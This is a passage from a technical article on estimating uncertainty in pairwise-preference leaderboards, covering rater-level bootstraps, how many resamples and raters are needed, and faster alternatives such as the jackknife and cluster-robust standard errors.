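| WD | 3,331.8 | 30 | 222 | 3.48 |

Raters in HUMAINE and MT-Bench made almost the same number of comparisons each, but MT-Bench has far fewer items, so the choice of bootstrap should matter more for MT-Bench. It should matter most for WD, although WD had only five raters, too few for a precise rater-level bootstrap. *WorldJen* belongs near the bottom of the table. Its seven annotators each made about 385 comparisons among six video generators and saw each generator about 128 times. At the same correlation, its published intervals would be 2.7 times too narrow.

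These figures are calculated from an assumed correlation. The real correlation will differ between datasets and items, and most of the figures would be higher if some raters judged more comparisons than others. Aczel and colleagues did not run a comparison-level bootstrap alongside their own, so their results can't confirm the pattern.

The type of difference between raters matters too. In the rater-quality model, if an item should win with probability p, a rater with quality q picks it with probability 1/2 + q(p − 1/2). If p is 0.6 and quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 across raters, the probability of picking the item has a standard deviation of only 0.02, which corresponds to a ρ below 0.002. Carelessness pulls every rater towards 50%, which is a small change when the items are closely matched. If p is 0.9 and the average quality is 0.8, ρ rises to about 0.04. Redrawing single comparisons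 therefore loses little of the uncertainty between close rivals if raters differ only in care, but much more if they differ in what they like. A habit of clicking on the left also does little harm when the study randomizes the sides, because it favours no item in particular.

### Evidence from real data

In the clearest test of the two bootstraps, *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, Bakshy and Eckles (2013) used Facebook records of whether people clicked on ads, search results and news feed stories. They split the users at random into 100 groups, paired the groups to make 50 experiments, and repeated this with ten different splits. None of the 500 experiments had a real effect, because Facebook had treated all the groups alike. A correct 95% interval for the difference should therefore exclude zero in about 5% of them.

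Each interval came from 500 random reweightings of the data. When each observation had its own weight, the intervals were much too narrow. With two weeks of search data, nearly half of the experiments showed a "significant" difference that did not exist. That rate implies that the true standard error was about 2.9 times the estimate. Giving all of a user's observations the same weight brought the false positive rate to about the intended level. Grouping the observations by item instead often left too many false positives, and weighting users and items together produced slightly fewer than intended.

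The error from single-observation weights grew with time. Much of each extra day's data came from people already in the sample, so ν rose roughly in line with the number of days. In one of the 100 search groups, the average user saw 4.7 different results, while ν was 35.5. Heavy users and repeated displays of the same result together explain the gap.

Bakshy and Eckles also found that redrawing only people can understate uncertainty. In simulated experiments where the treatment helped some ads and hurt others, a nominal 95% interval from user-level weights covered the truth only 87.5% of the time at moderate settings. This is one reason to consider redrawing prompts as well as raters.

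The Facebook results probably overstate the danger for leaderboards. Each user was in only one of the two groups, so a person who clicks on everything raised that group's average but not the other's. When a rater compares two items, such general tendencies cancel out and leave only the rater's preference between the items, which is usually a smaller source of variation.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, came closer to the leaderboard setting, since each of their annotators judged every system's output. For each of two qualities, coherence and repetition, they had 60 crowdworkers score summaries from five sources. They fitted a model in which annotators differ both in harshness and in which systems they prefer. Then they set all the systems equal in the model and simulated new studies, each with 100 documents and three judgments per summary, varying the number of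 annotators from 3 to 300. Standard tests that treat the judgments as independent found false differences up to eight times as often as they should, and the problem was worse with fewer annotators. The formula predicts this, since ν rises when fewer people make the same number of judgments.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) comes closest to measuring the lost uncertainty for pairwise preferences. Seven students each read 60 pairs of short stories by language models and chose the better story in each pair. Each of the three matchups had 20 pairs, and so received 140 votes. In one matchup, OpenAI's GPT-5 won 60% of the votes against the older GPT-4o. If the votes were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 68%, and GPT-5 would be the clear winner. The study's own interval, which allows for differences between annotators and between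 story pairs, runs from 43% to 78%.

Across the three matchups, the published intervals are 1.8 to 2.2 times as wide as they would be if votes were independent. Under that assumption, two of the three results would have looked significant, but neither is significant by the published intervals. The widening comes mostly from differences between annotators. One preferred the models trained for reasoning in 80% of all pairs, and another in only 37%. The median annotator variance in the study's fits corresponds to a ρ of about 0.1, which with 20 votes per annotator would by itself make the standard error 1.7 times larger. Seven annotators are too few to estimate ρ precisely, but the result suggests that the 0.05 assumed above is not too high, at least for matters of taste such as fiction. The study also has many exposures per item, because each matchup has only two models.

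Wider intervals do not always change the ranking. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks four language models by the research proposals they write, using 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups. Each group contains all six pairings of four proposals on the same literature, so each proposal appears in three comparisons, about as many as a codec has per rater in IHQ-all. The groups are shared topics rather than raters, but the arithmetic is the same. Redrawing whole groups instead of single pairs made the Bradley-Terry intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the order of the models was the same in all 10,000 resamples under both methods because the gaps between them were large.

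Grouping votes by the wrong unit can hide dependence between them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) tested whether Arena votes are independent by allowing for any correlation between votes on the same prompt. The standard errors barely changed (median ratio 1.000), and the paper concluded that differences between models are hard to detect because the margins are small, not because votes are dependent. But Arena visitors write their own prompts, so most prompts probably occur only once. If so, ν is close to 1, and the standard errors could not have changed much even if votes on the same prompt were strongly correlated. The test did not group votes by user.

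### When redrawing comparisons is good enough

When each rater rarely sees any given item, the two bootstraps should nearly agree, just as they coincide when everyone votes once. Arena may be such a case. Its 2024 dataset averages 2.7 conversations per user, which understates ν because some people vote often. For example, if one user in a hundred had cast 50 votes and the others had shared the rest equally, ν would be about 11. But if all 427 models on the text leaderboard appeared equally often, even a person with 50 votes would see a given model 0.23 times on average, so their taste could hardly distort its score.

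Arena probably understates uncertainty only slightly by treating votes as independent, at least for a typical model. The argument is weaker for new and leading models, which the platform shows more often. If a model appeared in 5% of battles, someone with 50 votes would see it two or three times. Arena could settle this by computing ν separately for the votes on each model, which requires only user IDs.

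Redrawing comparisons is also defensible for a fixed panel, such as a company's own testers. Differences between the raters are then part of the quantity being estimated, so the true variance is just σ²ₑᵣᵣₒᵣ/N. If the ten raters in the first example are the only people who matter and never change their minds, A's share is exactly 60%, with no uncertainty, and the comparison-level standard error of 0.049 is too large. Redrawing comparisons separately within each rater's record corrects this exactly. But when ρ is 0.05, the ordinary comparison-level bootstrap overstates the standard error by only about 3%, so it is good enough.

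Where the correlation is high, the same interval can be much too narrow or much too wide, depending on the claim. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran language models several times on each coding problem in a set. A model that solved a problem once usually solved it again, and the correlation between runs on the same problem was about 0.74. An interval that treated all the runs as independent was about half as wide as it should be for a claim about coding problems in general, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about those particular problems.

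Even with a fixed panel, some uncertainty remains because people do not always repeat their choices. In *Video2World*, raters unknowingly judged one pair a second time, and only 8 of 12 gave the same answer. Studies that treat the panel as fixed should say so, as *DiRAFT* (2026) does. It compares synthetic financial transcripts using two annotators, redraws pairs of transcripts while keeping both annotators' judgments for each pair, and states that the results do not estimate variation across a population of annotators. Redrawing the annotators would have helped little, since half of all resamples would contain only one of them.

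Sometimes comparisons have to be redrawn one by one because the published data do not identify the raters. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 human evaluations of text summarizers and found that only 26 fully described how the work was divided among annotators. A study with 100 summaries and three judgments of each could have used three people or 300. If the average number of judgments per rater is known, a reader can still multiply the reported standard error by √(1 + eρ) for a few plausible values of ρ and check whether the leader stays ahead.

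## How many resamples and how many raters are needed

A rater-level bootstrap has two sources of error. The first is Monte Carlo error: because the number of resamples, B, is finite, a second run on the same data with new random draws gives slightly different results. The second comes from the number of raters, R. A small group of raters may not resemble the population, and every resample is drawn from that group. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) shows that taking more resamples reduces Monte Carlo error but does not correct for an unrepresentative sample. Reducing the second error requires more raters.

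### Monte Carlo error

Each resample either puts a given item first or doesn't, so a top-1 share behaves like the result of a poll of B resamples. If the true share is p, its Monte Carlo error (as a standard error) is

√(p(1 − p)/B).

With B resamples, a bootstrap standard error has a relative Monte Carlo error of about 1/√(2B). Poi (2004), in *From the help desk*, gives the general formula, √((2 + γ)/(4B)), where γ measures how much heavier the tails of the resampled scores are than those of a normal distribution. If γ is 2 instead of 0, the same precision takes twice as many resamples. Heavy tails are likely for an item that goes unbeaten in some resamples.

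| B | Error of a 50% top-1 share | Error of a 98% top-1 share | Relative error of a standard error | Error of one end of a 95% percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 1.4 points | 7.1% | 0.27 standard errors |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.4 points | 2.2% | 0.08 standard errors |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.1 points | 0.7% | 0.03 standard errors |

The last two columns assume normally distributed scores. The ends of a percentile interval are less precise than a standard error because they depend on fewer resamples. All B scores contribute to the standard error, but with 1,000 resamples only 25 scores lie below the lower end of a 95% interval. This end has a Monte Carlo error of about 2.67/√B standard errors. Each end of an interval computed as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors has an error of only 1.39/√B standard errors, but that interval cannot reflect a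 skewed distribution. The percentile interval needs about 3.7 times as many resamples to be equally precise.

The number of resamples can change the conclusion when a lead is close to the threshold. In the three-item example from the start, A led B by 70 points with a standard error of 35, and the 95% interval began at about 2 points. With 1,000 resamples, the lower end has a Monte Carlo error of about 3 points. Nearly a quarter of analysts who ran the same bootstrap on the same data would get an interval that includes zero and conclude that A's lead is uncertain. With 10,000 resamples, about 1% would.

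When the scores are not normal, the analyst can estimate the error of an interval endpoint by what Hesterberg calls "bootstrapping the bootstrap". The analyst draws B values with replacement from the B saved scores, recomputes the endpoint, and repeats. This is quick because the ranking model does not have to be refitted. In one of Hesterberg's examples, a 95% interval from 10.09 to 25.40 had errors of 0.066 and 0.141 at its two endpoints, even with 10,000 resamples.

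The error formula for a top-1 share wrongly gives zero when an item comes first in every resample. By a common rule of thumb, if something never happens in B tries, its true rate is probably below 3/B. An item that comes first in all 10,000 resamples therefore has a true top-1 share of at least 99.97%, with 95% confidence.

### Published advice on the number of resamples

Recommendations range from 25 resamples to 15,000, mainly because they are meant to control different errors. Hesterberg reports that Efron and Tibshirani suggested in 1993 that 200 resamples, or even 25, are enough for a standard error, and 1,000 for a confidence interval. Stata defaults to 50 resamples, and its manual recommends 50 to 200 for standard errors.

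Efron and Tibshirani considered the two errors together. With 20 raters, a standard error is uncertain by about 16%, as explained below, and using 200 resamples raises this to 17%, so more resamples would hardly help. But by the same reasoning, more resamples are needed when there are many raters. With 1,977 raters, the uncertainty from the raters is about 1.6%, and using 200 resamples raises the total to 5.2%.

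Hesterberg treats the data as fixed and asks how much two analysts of the same data could disagree. He recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use. His stricter standard requires a 95% probability that a computed interval end cuts off between 2.25% and 2.75% of the ideal bootstrap distribution, where the target is 2.5%. Solving 1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975/B) = 0.0025 gives almost 15,000 resamples. An interval built from the bootstrap standard error needs about 5,000. He acknowledges that intervals from fewer resamples are right about as often on average, because some are too short and others too long. He compares this to flipping a coin to choose between a 94% and a 96% interval.

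Davidson and MacKinnon (2001), in *Bootstrap Tests*, find that when a bootstrap is used to decide whether a difference is significant, too few resamples make a real difference less likely to be detected. In one of their simulations, a test at the 1% level detected the effect 50% of the time with 99 resamples and would have detected it 62% of the time with unlimited resamples. To keep this loss to about 1%, they suggest at least 399 resamples for a test at the 5% level and 1,499 at the 1% level.

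Andrews and Buchinsky (2000), in *A Three-Step Method for Choosing the Number of Bootstrap Repetitions*, let the analyst set the largest acceptable percentage difference between a bootstrap result and the result with unlimited resamples. Their method calculates an initial number of resamples, runs them, and uses the results to check whether more are needed. Poi applies it to a regression on car data and asks for standard errors within 5% of the values unlimited resamples would give, with 99% probability. The first step gives 1,326 resamples. The distribution of the resampled estimates has slightly heavy tails, which raises the total to 1,454.

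Estimating how often a rare outcome occurs to within a set percentage of its value takes many resamples. If an item comes first in 1.5% of resamples, estimating that share to within a tenth of its value, with 95% probability, takes about 25,000 resamples. Estimating it to within half a percentage point takes about 2,300, and that precision is enough for most readers of a leaderboard.

### Were 1,000 resamples enough for HUMAINE?

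Aczel and colleagues used 10,000 resamples for seven of their datasets but only 1,000 for HUMAINE, because one of the methods took about 15 minutes per fit. They compared three methods by how often each put the top chatbot on the public HUMAINE leaderboard first:

| Method | Top-1 share | Monte Carlo error |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, their own rater-quality model | 98.5% | 0.4 points |
| Bayes-BT, a Bradley-Terry model with a prior | 97.4% | 0.5 points |
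| Crowd-BT, an older rater-quality model | 82.7% | 1.2 points |

If each method had its own independent resamples, the Monte Carlo error of the difference between two methods is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. For BBQ and Bayes-BT this is 0.63 points, so their difference of 1.1 points is 1.7 Monte Carlo errors, and another run could plausibly reverse their order. Crowd-BT is more than 11 Monte Carlo errors below Bayes-BT. One thousand resamples are therefore enough to show that Crowd-BT is less stable here and that the other two nearly always produce the same winner, but not that BBQ is better than Bayes-BT. With 3,000 independent resamples, the same difference between BBQ and Bayes-BT would be about three Monte Carlo errors.

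A solution that needs less computation is to use the same resamples for every method, by saving the rater weights or the random seed. An unusual draw of raters is likely to affect all the methods, and the shared effects cancel when the methods are compared. BBQ missed the expected winner in 15 resamples and Bayes-BT missed it in 26. If they shared resamples and 10 of the misses coincided, BBQ alone would have missed in 5 and Bayes-BT alone in 16. The standard error of the difference would then be 0.46 points, and the gap between the methods would be 2.4 standard errors. If Bayes-BT also missed in all 15 of the resamples where BBQ did, the gap would be 3.3 standard errors. Aczel and colleagues don't say whether the methods shared resamples.

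Their tests of different priors include a repeat of the main experiment's settings, so we can use them to check the formula. For 28 image codecs, Bayes-BT chose the expected winner in 75.3% of resamples in the main experiment and 76.9% in the repeat. All the shares in the repeat are whole tenths of a percent, which suggests that it used 1,000 resamples. The expected error of the difference would then be 1.4 points, close to the observed difference of 1.6 points. All six such repeats, across two datasets, are within 1.3 expected errors of the main result.

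The repeats agree less well on Kendall's tau, which measures the agreement between two full rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. For BBQ on the same codecs, the average tau was 0.9211 in the main experiment and 0.9275 in a repeat. The Monte Carlo error of an average is the standard deviation across resamples divided by √B. For this gap to be as small as two Monte Carlo errors, tau would need a standard deviation of about 0.1, equivalent to 19 of the 378 pairs of codecs changing order. Such a large spread is implausible because the average resample disagreed with the reference ranking on only about 15 pairs. The two runs probably differed in something other than the random draws, such as the reference ranking.

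Differences in tau can also be too small to mean anything. In the main experiment on these codecs, BBQ had an average tau of 0.9211 and Crowd-BT had 0.9210. Reversing a single pair changes tau by 0.0053, about 50 times the difference between the two methods. Even 10,000 resamples would probably not show which method is ahead.

### Too few raters

With very few raters, there are few distinct resamples. Two resamples are the same if each rater appears equally often in both, regardless of the order of the draws, so R raters allow (2R − 1)!/(R!(R − 1)!) distinct resamples. This is 126 for five raters, 1,716 for seven, and about 69 billion for twenty.

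Aczel and colleagues drew 10,000 resamples from the five raters in WD, but five raters can form only 126 distinct combinations. The combination in which every rater appears once has a probability of 3.84%, so it should have come up about 384 times. An analyst could instead fit each combination once and weight the results by their probabilities, which would remove the Monte Carlo error and take about 1/80 as many fits. This exact method needs fewer than 10,000 fits for up to eight raters.

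Exact enumeration also shows which raters the result depends on. On WD, Crowd-BT failed to pick the expected winner in 0.71% of resamples. One particular rater fills at least four of the five places in 0.67% of resamples, so the failures might all come from resamples that this person dominates. A list of the 126 results would show whether they do.

Neither method adds information when there are only five raters. If R raters contribute equally and their contributions are roughly normal, the bootstrap standard error has a relative error of about 1/√(2(R − 1)) from the choice of raters. As in the earlier ten-rater example, it is also too small on average, by a factor of about √((R − 1)/R), because raters vary less around their own average than around the population's. A percentile interval also doesn't account for uncertainty in the estimated spread, whereas the classical t interval does so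 by being wider in small samples.

| Dataset | Raters | Relative error of the standard error | Downward bias | True coverage of a 95% percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WD | 5 | 35% | 11% | 85% |
| HiFiC | 20 | 16% | 2.5% | 93% |
| ConHa | 40 | 11% | 1.3% | 94% |
| IHQ-all | 112 | 7% | 0.4% | 95% |
| HUMAINE | 1,977 | 1.6% | 0.03% | 95% |

These figures are for a simple average over raters, so they are only a guide for a fitted ranking. They are also optimistic if some raters made many more comparisons than others. In the earlier example, four raters made 10 comparisons each and a fifth made 60. Dividing the total of 100 comparisons by the duplication coefficient gives the equivalent of only 2.5 equally busy raters.

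Resampling separately within groups of raters can make the bias worse, because the bias then depends on the size of each group. Hesterberg describes a British survey of welfare fraud with two people in each stratum, where the ordinary bootstrap standard error would be about 29% too small (a factor of √(1/2)). A preference study that recruited two raters from each of 30 countries and resampled them within countries would have the same problem, despite having 60 raters.

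Hesterberg also gives a simple correction, the expanded percentile interval, which uses percentiles further out in the tails. With 20 raters, a 95% interval runs from about the 1.6th percentile to the 98.4th instead of from the 2.5th to the 97.5th. With five raters, it runs from about the 0.1th to the 99.9th, and its endpoints depend on resamples that consist almost entirely of one rater.

No such correction exists for a top-1 share, which can be badly misleading when the raters happen to agree. Suppose that five raters would each put the same item first, and that their combined data do too in every resample, giving a top-1 share of 100%. If 20% of the population would put another item first, a random group of five includes none of those people 33% of the time. Even a minority of 45% would be missing from about 5% of such groups. Full agreement among 20 raters would be much stronger evidence,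 because a minority of 20% would be missing from only about 1% of groups that size.

### Advice from research on few clusters

Economists face the same problem when their data come from only a few states or schools. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, report that the usual cluster-robust tests find too many false effects with 5 to 30 clusters. In their simulations, tests that should have had a 5% false positive rate had a 10% rate. The cluster bootstrap-t method reduced this to 5%.

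For a leaderboard, this method would still redraw whole raters. In each resample, the analyst would subtract A's original lead over B from the resampled lead and divide the difference by that resample's cluster-robust standard error. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios replace the usual −1.96 and 1.96. If the 97.5th percentile is 2.6, the lower end of the interval is the original lead minus 2.6 standard errors. When there is no formula for the standard error, Poi suggests a second bootstrap inside each resample, but even 1,000 outer and 50 inner resamples would require 50,000 fits. The method produces intervals for scores and leads, but not for top-1 shares.

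There is no agreed minimum number of raters. *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2025) says we cannot know when there are enough clusters (here, raters), because other features of the data can matter greatly. It also says that the most common cluster-robust standard errors are the worst choice and that better ones are readily available. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2022) warns that intervals can be too narrow even with many clusters. On a leaderboard, this could happen to a new item that only six of 500 raters have seen, so the number of raters who have seen each item matters more than the total.

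### Choosing B from the decision

The number of resamples should depend on what the analyst wants to decide. Estimating a top-1 share p with a Monte Carlo error of e takes p(1 − p)/e² resamples, which is at most 0.25/e². An error of one percentage point takes up to 2,500 resamples, and half a point takes up to 10,000. For the ends of a percentile interval, 10,000 is a sensible default. With eight or fewer raters, the analyst can fit every distinct resample instead, but should not put much trust in the result.

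If the decision depends on a threshold, the analyst can stop resampling as soon as the answer is clear. Davidson and MacKinnon start with 99 resamples and test whether the result is above or below the threshold, at a strict significance level such as 0.001. If the answer is unclear, they increase the total to 199, then 399, and so on up to 12,799. In one set of simulations, this rule used about 2,000 resamples on average and disagreed with the ideal test in 0.85% of cases, compared with 2.1% for a fixed 1,999 resamples.

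Suppose an analyst declares a winner only if that model comes first in at least 95% of resamples. At the shares reported for HUMAINE, Crowd-BT would usually fail this test after the first 99 resamples. BBQ would usually pass by 399, while Bayes-BT, whose share is closer to 95%, would typically need 800 to 1,600. If the share is still too close to 95% to decide at the maximum number of resamples, the analyst should report it with its Monte Carlo error and call the result borderline.

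## What to do when each fit is slow

On HUMAINE, the largest dataset that Aczel and colleagues used, a single fit of the rater-quality model Crowd-BT takes about 15 minutes. At that rate, 1,000 resamples would take more than 10 days on one processor, and 10,000 would take about 104 days.

Aczel and colleagues timed three methods on one resample from each dataset. BBQ, their own rater-quality model, never took more than a few seconds. Bayes-BT, a Bradley-Terry model with a prior, was slightly faster than BBQ on most datasets but slow on WD. Crowd-BT was slower than BBQ on every dataset. If a BBQ fit takes five seconds, 10,000 resamples take about 14 hours.

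These timings are for particular programs. The Crowd-BT program was highly optimized C code, which should have favoured it over BBQ, written in plain NumPy, a Python library. But it came from Google Research, simplifies the published method and ran with its default settings, so another program for the same model might be much faster. Aczel and Theis also disclose that they worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells rankings and rater evaluations based on such models. Crowd-BT was also slower in an older test on a different task. In *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017), 100 runs of Crowd-BT took about 10 minutes, compared with 18 seconds for a method that calculates its updates directly from formulas.

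### Why a Bradley-Terry fit is cheap

A Bradley-Terry resample is a weighted sum of the raters' win tables. HUMAINE has 27 items, so each table holds 27 × 26 = 702 counts, and adding up all 1,977 tables takes about 1.4 million multiplications. The fit then uses only the summed table of 702 numbers, so it would take no longer if the raters had made 100 million comparisons. Bayes-BT has the same advantage because its prior applies only to the items.

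WD has only 30 items, so table size cannot explain why Bayes-BT was slow there. The simple iteration probably needed many passes. Newton's method usually needs far fewer, because it uses the curvature of the likelihood to choose the direction and length of each step. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) uses it for a platform where people compare AI agents that operate a computer, and in an example with five agents it reached the solution in five steps. At that rate, 10,000 Bradley-Terry fits for HUMAINE should take minutes at most.

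A rater-quality model can't use the combined table, because the fit also estimates how much weight each rater gets, which requires keeping the raters' records separate. On HUMAINE, the model estimates 1,977 rater qualities as well as 27 item strengths, and every pass uses the individual records.

### How BBQ works

In BBQ, as described earlier, rater r makes an informed choice with probability qᵣ and otherwise flips a coin. An item with a Bradley-Terry win probability of p therefore gets the rater's vote with probability qᵣp + (1 − qᵣ)/2. Nobody observes which choices were informed, so BBQ estimates this for each one. If the rater picked that item, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the choice was informed:

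γ = qᵣp / (qᵣp + (1 − qᵣ)/2).

For a pair in which the favourite wins 90% of informed choices, γ takes these values:

| Rater's quality | Picks the favourite | Picks the underdog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

A vote for the underdog counts as 0.64 of a win if it comes from the better rater and 0.05 if it comes from the worse one. A combined table would count each as one win.

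Each pass of the fit calculates γ for every comparison and then applies two formulas. The first is the quality update given earlier, with the sum of the rater's γ values as the expected number of informed choices. The second updates the items:

λᵢ = (Wᵢ + a − 1) / (Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ/(λᵢ + λⱼ) + b).

Here Wᵢ is the sum of γ over the comparisons that item i won, Mᵢⱼ is the sum of γ over all comparisons between i and j, and a and b are the shape and rate of the Gamma prior. If every γ is 1, this is the update for Bayes-BT. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 as well removes the prior and leaves Zermelo's iteration.

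For example, suppose a rater with a current quality of 0.8 has made ten comparisons like those in the table, picking the favourite eight times and the underdog twice. Each pick of the favourite has a γ of 0.88 and each pick of the underdog has a γ of 0.44, so the ten values add up to 7.9. With the same prior as before, the new quality is (7.9 + 9)/(10 + 10), or 0.85. The favourite gets credit for 7.0 wins instead of eight, and the underdog for 0.9 instead of two.

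This procedure is an Expectation-Maximization (EM) algorithm, so no pass can make the fit worse. Aczel and colleagues show that it converges to a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters bring no first-order improvement. That point need not be the best solution. Suppose half the raters always choose A over B and the other half always choose B. The model fits equally well with the first group as informed and the second as guessing, or the reverse. A third stationary point, with A and B equally strong and all raters equally good, fits worse, but the algorithm stays there if it starts there. Real raters rarely divide so sharply, but the starting point can still matter. Bayes-BT doesn't have this problem with the prior used here, because its objective has a single peak.

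The stopping rule also affects the running time and the answer. Aczel and colleagues stop BBQ and Bayes-BT when no score changes by more than one rating point between passes. A score can still be more than one point from its final value when the fit stops. If each change is 0.9 times as large as the one before, a score that changed by one point in the last pass would change by another nine if the fit kept running.

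### How Crowd-BT differs

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT. Each rater has a reliability η, the probability of agreeing with the true preference in a pair. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability that i beats j, the rater picks i with probability

ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p).

A perfect rater has an η of 1, and someone who answers at random has an η of 0.5. A rater with an η near 0 nearly always gives the wrong answer, out of malice or because they misunderstood the task.

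For reliabilities of at least 0.5, Crowd-BT's formula is the same as BBQ's with q = 2η − 1. Below 0.5, Crowd-BT can reverse a contrary rater's votes and use them as evidence, whereas BBQ can only ignore them because its quality stops at zero. Reversing the votes helps if the rater swapped the buttons, but it is risky if the rater has a minority taste, because the model then counts their votes for A as evidence for B.

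Chen and colleagues fit the model by alternating between two searches. The first holds the raters' reliabilities fixed and improves the item scores with L-BFGS, which follows the gradient and estimates the curvature from its recent steps. The second holds the scores fixed and improves the reliabilities with Newton steps that keep each one between 0 and 1. No formula gives either answer directly, so each search may take many steps. The objective can have several peaks, so Chen and colleagues recommend starting with every reliability η at 1 and fitting the scores first, as long as most raters are better than random.

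Like BBQ, a gradient method that shortens any step that fails to improve the fit reaches a stationary point under standard conditions, so Aczel and colleagues' general statement that gradient-based methods have no guarantee of convergence is too strong. BBQ's practical advantage is that it has no step size to choose.

Models other than Crowd-BT are also slow to refit. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) still includes Crowd-BT as a baseline, along with other models that iteratively estimate item scores and rater precision together.

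### Saving time with the same model

Running fewer resamples is the simplest way to save time. With 200 resamples, Crowd-BT on HUMAINE would take 50 hours, but a top-1 share near 50% would have a Monte Carlo error of 3.5 percentage points.

The fits can run in parallel without affecting the statistical results, because no resample depends on another. A hundred processors could complete the 10,000 Crowd-BT fits in 25 hours, though the total computing time would still be 2,500 hours. Each processor needs its own random numbers, because two processors with the same seed would produce identical resamples.

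Weighting raters is also faster than copying their records. A rater's weight doesn't affect their estimated quality, so a program can calculate that quality once per pass, however many times the rater was drawn. A typical resample of HUMAINE contains about 1,250 of the 1,977 raters, so this cuts the work in each pass by about 37%.

An analyst can also start each fit from the full-data solution. For a Bradley-Terry model this changes only the running time, because the likelihood has a single peak. For a rater-quality model it can make the ranking look too stable. In the example with two opposing groups, suppose the full-data solution treats the first group as informed. A fit that starts there can stay there even in a resample where the second group is larger. A loose stopping rule has a similar effect, because a slow algorithm may stop almost where it started. The analyst can check for both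 problems by refitting a few dozen resamples from a neutral starting point with a strict stopping rule.

### One Newton step per resample

A more drastic shortcut replaces each refit with a single Newton step from the full-data solution. For each rater, the analyst calculates two things once: sᵣ, the rater's actual wins minus the expected wins for each item, and Jᵣ, the rater's contribution to the curvature. For a resample with weights w₁, …, w_R, the estimated change in the scores is

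(w₁J₁ + … + w_R J_R)⁻¹ (w₁s₁ + … + w_R s_R),

with one item's score fixed so that the inverse exists.

The earlier example with five raters shows how accurate this is. Four of them split their 20 comparisons of A and B evenly, and the fifth always chose A. Using only these comparisons, A's lead depends on how often the fifth rater comes up:

| Times the fifth rater comes up | A's lead from a full refit | A's lead after one Newton step |
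|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 147 | 143 |
| 3 | 241 | 215 |
| 4 | 382 | 288 |
| 5 | no finite value | 360 |

The step is accurate for small changes but too short for large increases in the lead, so it would make the upper end of an interval too low. It also turns the tie in the first row, which covers a third of all resamples, into a narrow win for B. A second step corrects most of the error, raising the 215 to 240.

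Approximating each refit saves little time for a plain Bradley-Terry model, since a full fit takes only a few more steps. It can save more for a rater-quality model, but the calculation must also account for how each rater's quality changes when the item scores change. The approximation will fail if a resample moves the solution from one local maximum to another.

### Leaving out one rater at a time

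The jackknife is an older relative of the bootstrap. It refits the ranking once for each rater, with that rater left out, and calculates the variance of a score as

(R − 1)/R × Σᵣ (score without rater r − full-data score)².

In the five-rater example, A's lead is 70 points. Leaving out the fifth rater reduces it to 0, and leaving out any of the others raises it to 89. The formula gives a standard error of 71 points, about twice the 35 points obtained by treating the 100 comparisons as independent. The separate results also show that A's lead depends on the fifth rater.

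MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Cluster-Robust Jackknife and Bootstrap Inference for Binary Response Models*, study this method for logistic regression, which includes the Bradley-Terry model. They point out that the full-data solution is usually a good starting point for each refit, and that the jackknife takes much less computation than refitting every bootstrap resample unless the number of clusters (here, raters) is extremely large.

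MT-Bench has 65 raters, so the jackknife needs 65 refits instead of 10,000. HUMAINE needs 1,977, which would take Crowd-BT 494 hours if each fit still took 15 minutes. That is nearly twice as long as the 1,000 resamples Aczel and colleagues ran. An analyst could instead divide the raters at random into 100 equal groups and leave out one group at a time. This would take 25 hours and give standard errors with a relative error of about 7% from the grouping.

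The jackknife has no Monte Carlo error when it leaves out single raters, but it produces a variance instead of a set of alternative leaderboards. The share of its refits in which an item comes first doesn't estimate that item's top-1 share, because leaving out one of 1,977 raters typically moves a score by only about 1/44 of its standard error. The same item may come first in every refit even if its lead is uncertain. To estimate a top-1 share, the analyst has to draw scores from a normal distribution with the jackknife variances and covariances.

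Leaving out one rater can also make an item unbeaten. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the variance may then be extremely large and unreliable, and that software should check for this. If a single rater recorded all of an item's losses, the item is certain to be unbeaten in exactly one jackknife fit and will be unbeaten in about 37% of bootstrap resamples.

They also replace each refit with one linear step, as in the previous method. In the five-rater example, this gives a standard error of 72 points instead of 71. According to the description of their software, *LOGITJACK*, the quick version is very similar to the full one in practice.

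The same approximation allows a bootstrap without any refitting. In the wild cluster bootstrap, the analyst multiplies each rater's sᵣ by +1 or −1 at random, applies one linear step, and divides the resulting change by its standard error. After many repetitions, the percentiles of these ratios set the ends of an interval, as in the bootstrap-t method described earlier. Like that method, the wild bootstrap provides intervals for scores and leads, not top-1 shares. It is also limited when there are few raters, because five raters have only 32 combinations of signs.

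MacKinnon and colleagues call redrawing whole clusters "extremely expensive" for nonlinear models. This is true of a general logistic regression, where every fit has to go through all the observations, but a plain Bradley-Terry model can be refit quickly from the win tables.

### A standard error from one fit

A cluster-robust standard error needs only the full-data fit. Kovuru and Jannu publish intervals of this kind for CoArena because, as they explain, each judge casts many votes and brings the same leanings to all of them. Their formula for the variances and covariances of the scores is

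G/(G − 1) × H⁻¹ (Σ u_g u_gᵀ) H⁻¹.

G is the number of judges, H is the curvature of the fitted likelihood, and u_g is the sum of actual minus expected results over judge g's votes. These differences largely cancel if they are random but accumulate if the judge consistently favours one agent.

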